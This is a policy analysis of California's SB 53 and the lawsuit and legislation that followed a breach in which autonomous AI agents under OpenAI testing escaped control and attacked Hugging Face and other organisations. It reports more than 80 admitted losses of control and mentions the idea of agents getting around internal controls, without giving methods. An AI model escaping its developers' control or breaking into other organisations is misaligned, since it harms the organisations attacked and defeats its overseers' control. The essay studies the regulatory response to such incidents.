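On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around internal controls. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

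OpenAI's request was narrow. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the attack on Hugging Face well, but not an agent that shuts down a hospital's computers without copying anything. In the passages that Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes, OpenAI asked for monitoring and better security, but not for outside audits, faster incident reports or larger penalties. A company could therefore comply by watching its models closely and still tell the state nothing.

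OpenAI also had reasons to want the change that had little to do with making amends. It had to improve its monitoring anyway, and an amendment would make its competitors do the same. The company was promoting what it calls reverse federalism, in which compatible state laws become the basis for a national standard. In June it had published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined clause by clause. These motives don't make the proposal a bad one, but they explain how OpenAI could tell Wiener in 2024 to leave frontier safety to the federal government and then ask California to do more of it two years later.

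Some coverage overstated OpenAI's reversal. Engadget wrote that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024, but Wiener did not introduce that bill until January 2025. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom about the costs of conflicting state rules, but Diario TI points out that the letter did not name SB 53. Diario TI concludes that OpenAI changed its emphasis rather than withdrawing formal opposition to SB 53, which is more accurate than Constantin's description of a law the company "once fought".

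Legislators had little time to respond in 2026 because their session ended on August 31. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed incident reporting among the things California needed to improve.

### The attorney general uses older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the breach in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that he was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Earlier in the year he had told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program, according to EIN Presswire's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

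Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the breach was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

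OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called these "80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53 was meant to inform the state about frontier risks, but Bonta still had to get basic facts by subpoena.

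The title page of the complaint names California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which deals with conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. It does not name SB 53, but that law could still play a part, because the state can base a claim of unlawful practice on a violation of another statute. One of Bonta's central allegations, that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, closely resembles a violation of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework.

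The remedies help explain his choice. Unlike SB 53, the older laws let him ask a court to change how a company tests its models, and he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could also count each misleading statement as a violation, which might make the total much larger.

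OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out his company for a problem every major AI lab had found. He cited the technical reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has added (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

Companies worried about broad AI rules have more to fear from this suit than from SB 53, because public nuisance law has no computation threshold or minimum revenue. If a judge decides that testing dangerous agents in a poorly secured environment is a nuisance, the same reasoning could apply to a 20-person startup. If SB 53 had defined incidents better and let Bonta seek injunctions, he would have had less reason to rely on nuisance law.

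### Whether the narrow rule grew

Critics such as Engine, the startup lobby that compared SB 1047 to the federal income tax, predicted in 2024 that a law limited to a few developers would eventually cover more. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* warns more broadly that states copy one another's worst ideas. It counts more than 1,500 state bills with some connection to AI.

The prediction could come true if lawmakers either extended the rules to more companies or demanded more of the companies already covered. Engine's comparison with the income tax is about the first possibility.

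Five measures provide a test. Two of them, California's SB 813 and AB 1405, appear in the table as introduced. SB 813 proposed having private organizations certify AI developers' safety practices and giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

| Measure | Date | More firms? | More duties on the same firms? | Could the July 2026 breaches explain it? |
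|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | The starting point | The starting point, with lighter duties than SB 1047 | No, it came earlier |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No, it uses the same revenue and computation thresholds | Yes, they answer to a second state | No, its thresholds were settled earlier |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by June 2026 | It is also aimed at frontier developers | Yes, they answer to a third state | No, it came earlier |
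| SB 813 | Introduced February 2025 | Any developer could apply, but none would have to | No, certification was voluntary | No, the proposal came earlier |
| AB 1405 | Introduced February 2025 | Yes, but the new firms are auditors | No | No, the proposal came earlier |

New York's RAISE Act is the best evidence on coverage. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* says the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations, in practice a handful of companies. An earlier version, described in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, applied to companies that spent more than $100 million on training, much like SB 1047. The change exempts startups that have raised a lot of money but have little revenue. Copying California therefore narrowed New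 York's law in at least that respect.

Companies covered by both states' laws have more to do. New York requires developers to register with the state from November 2026, according to WXXI News. But *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor, though meaningful, and emphasizes how closely the two laws agree. A developer that has already written one framework can probably reuse most of it. The extra work would be much greater if each state required different tests.

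SB 53 explains the spread of similar state laws better than the July breaches do, because New York and Illinois acted before the breaches. Ziosi and colleagues say that California's law inspired similar frameworks in both states. This is the part of the critics' prediction that has held up, although New York legislators were already working on their bill when Newsom signed SB 53, so California probably did more to shape the bill than to prompt it. Recent advances in AI capabilities also played a part. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, credits them with renewing attention to the risks.

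The breaches do explain the later pressure, including OpenAI's request and Bonta's lawsuit. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately, citing the incidents and warnings from people inside the industry. They would probably have done so even without California's frontier law, because autonomous agents had broken into several organizations.

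SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute when SB 813 and AB 1405 were introduced, so it cannot have inspired their original versions. Both bills are better understood as attempts to set up the system of outside checks that SB 53 later left out.

R Street's count of 1,500 bills includes any bill connected to AI, so it is weak evidence of whether frontier rules are expanding. California recently passed laws on children's use of companion chatbots and on toys with chatbots in them, which affect companies that will never train a frontier model. Those laws address different harms, and California was already passing laws like them before SB 53. DC Journal cites a Future of Privacy Forum report that found state lawmakers had moved from sweeping AI frameworks toward narrower rules based on transparency.

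SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year, which is too short a time to reject a prediction about what legislatures do over decades. California's Department of Technology will not make its first recommendations on the law's definitions until 2027. So far, most demands for change have been about what the largest developers must do, and another state has adopted the revenue threshold that protects smaller ones.

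### Washington's attempts to override the states

Federal officials have been trying to stop this growth since before SB 53 passed. In July 2025, the Senate voted to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules. *The high price of regulating AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued after the vote that overlapping state mandates burdened experimentation. That fall, supporters of preemption tried to put it into the annual defense bill, but that attempt also failed. Bonta and attorneys general from 35 other states and territories had objected to it, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, from the California Attorney General's Office.

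President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that called for a national framework to preempt state AI laws and directed the U.S. attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports the order's main argument, that 50 different sets of rules would be especially hard on startups. This argument is weak against SB 53, which exempts nearly all startups. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, because preemption requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that state law conflicts with federal law.

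In March 2026, the White House released the policy framework the order had promised. Hayden's *New IFS Report on State AI Laws* says the framework aims for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would replace state rules. Hayden found that state laws were less of a patchwork than the administration claimed, because they increasingly agreed with one another. New York's and California's laws on frontier models have converged, which supports his finding for those models, though not necessarily for other uses of AI.

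The most detailed proposal came in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft covers subjects ranging from workforce training to international standards, but that its rules for frontier models matter most to many AI companies. According to LawAI, the draft would combine disclosure and incident reporting rules much like SB 53's with a system of independent auditors, and would broadly preempt state law.

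Large developers could therefore end up with heavier duties under the federal draft than under SB 53, even though the draft is partly meant to limit state regulation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups within two weeks of the draft's release. California Attorney General Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to block state AI regulation, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He asked Congress for federal rules in September, so he does not object to them as such.

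On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on AI safety. Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Industry opposition had helped remove a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 a year earlier. The accord is voluntary, so it does not displace SB 53, and no one can enforce its promises in court.

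Federal officials may already be slowing AI releases more directly than California can. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration regularly prevents companies from releasing frontier models, using unspecified criteria. ARI wants a federal law to replace this practice, so it has an interest in describing it as arbitrary. Still, SB 53 gives California no power to hold back a model, and developers can find out in advance what the law requires.
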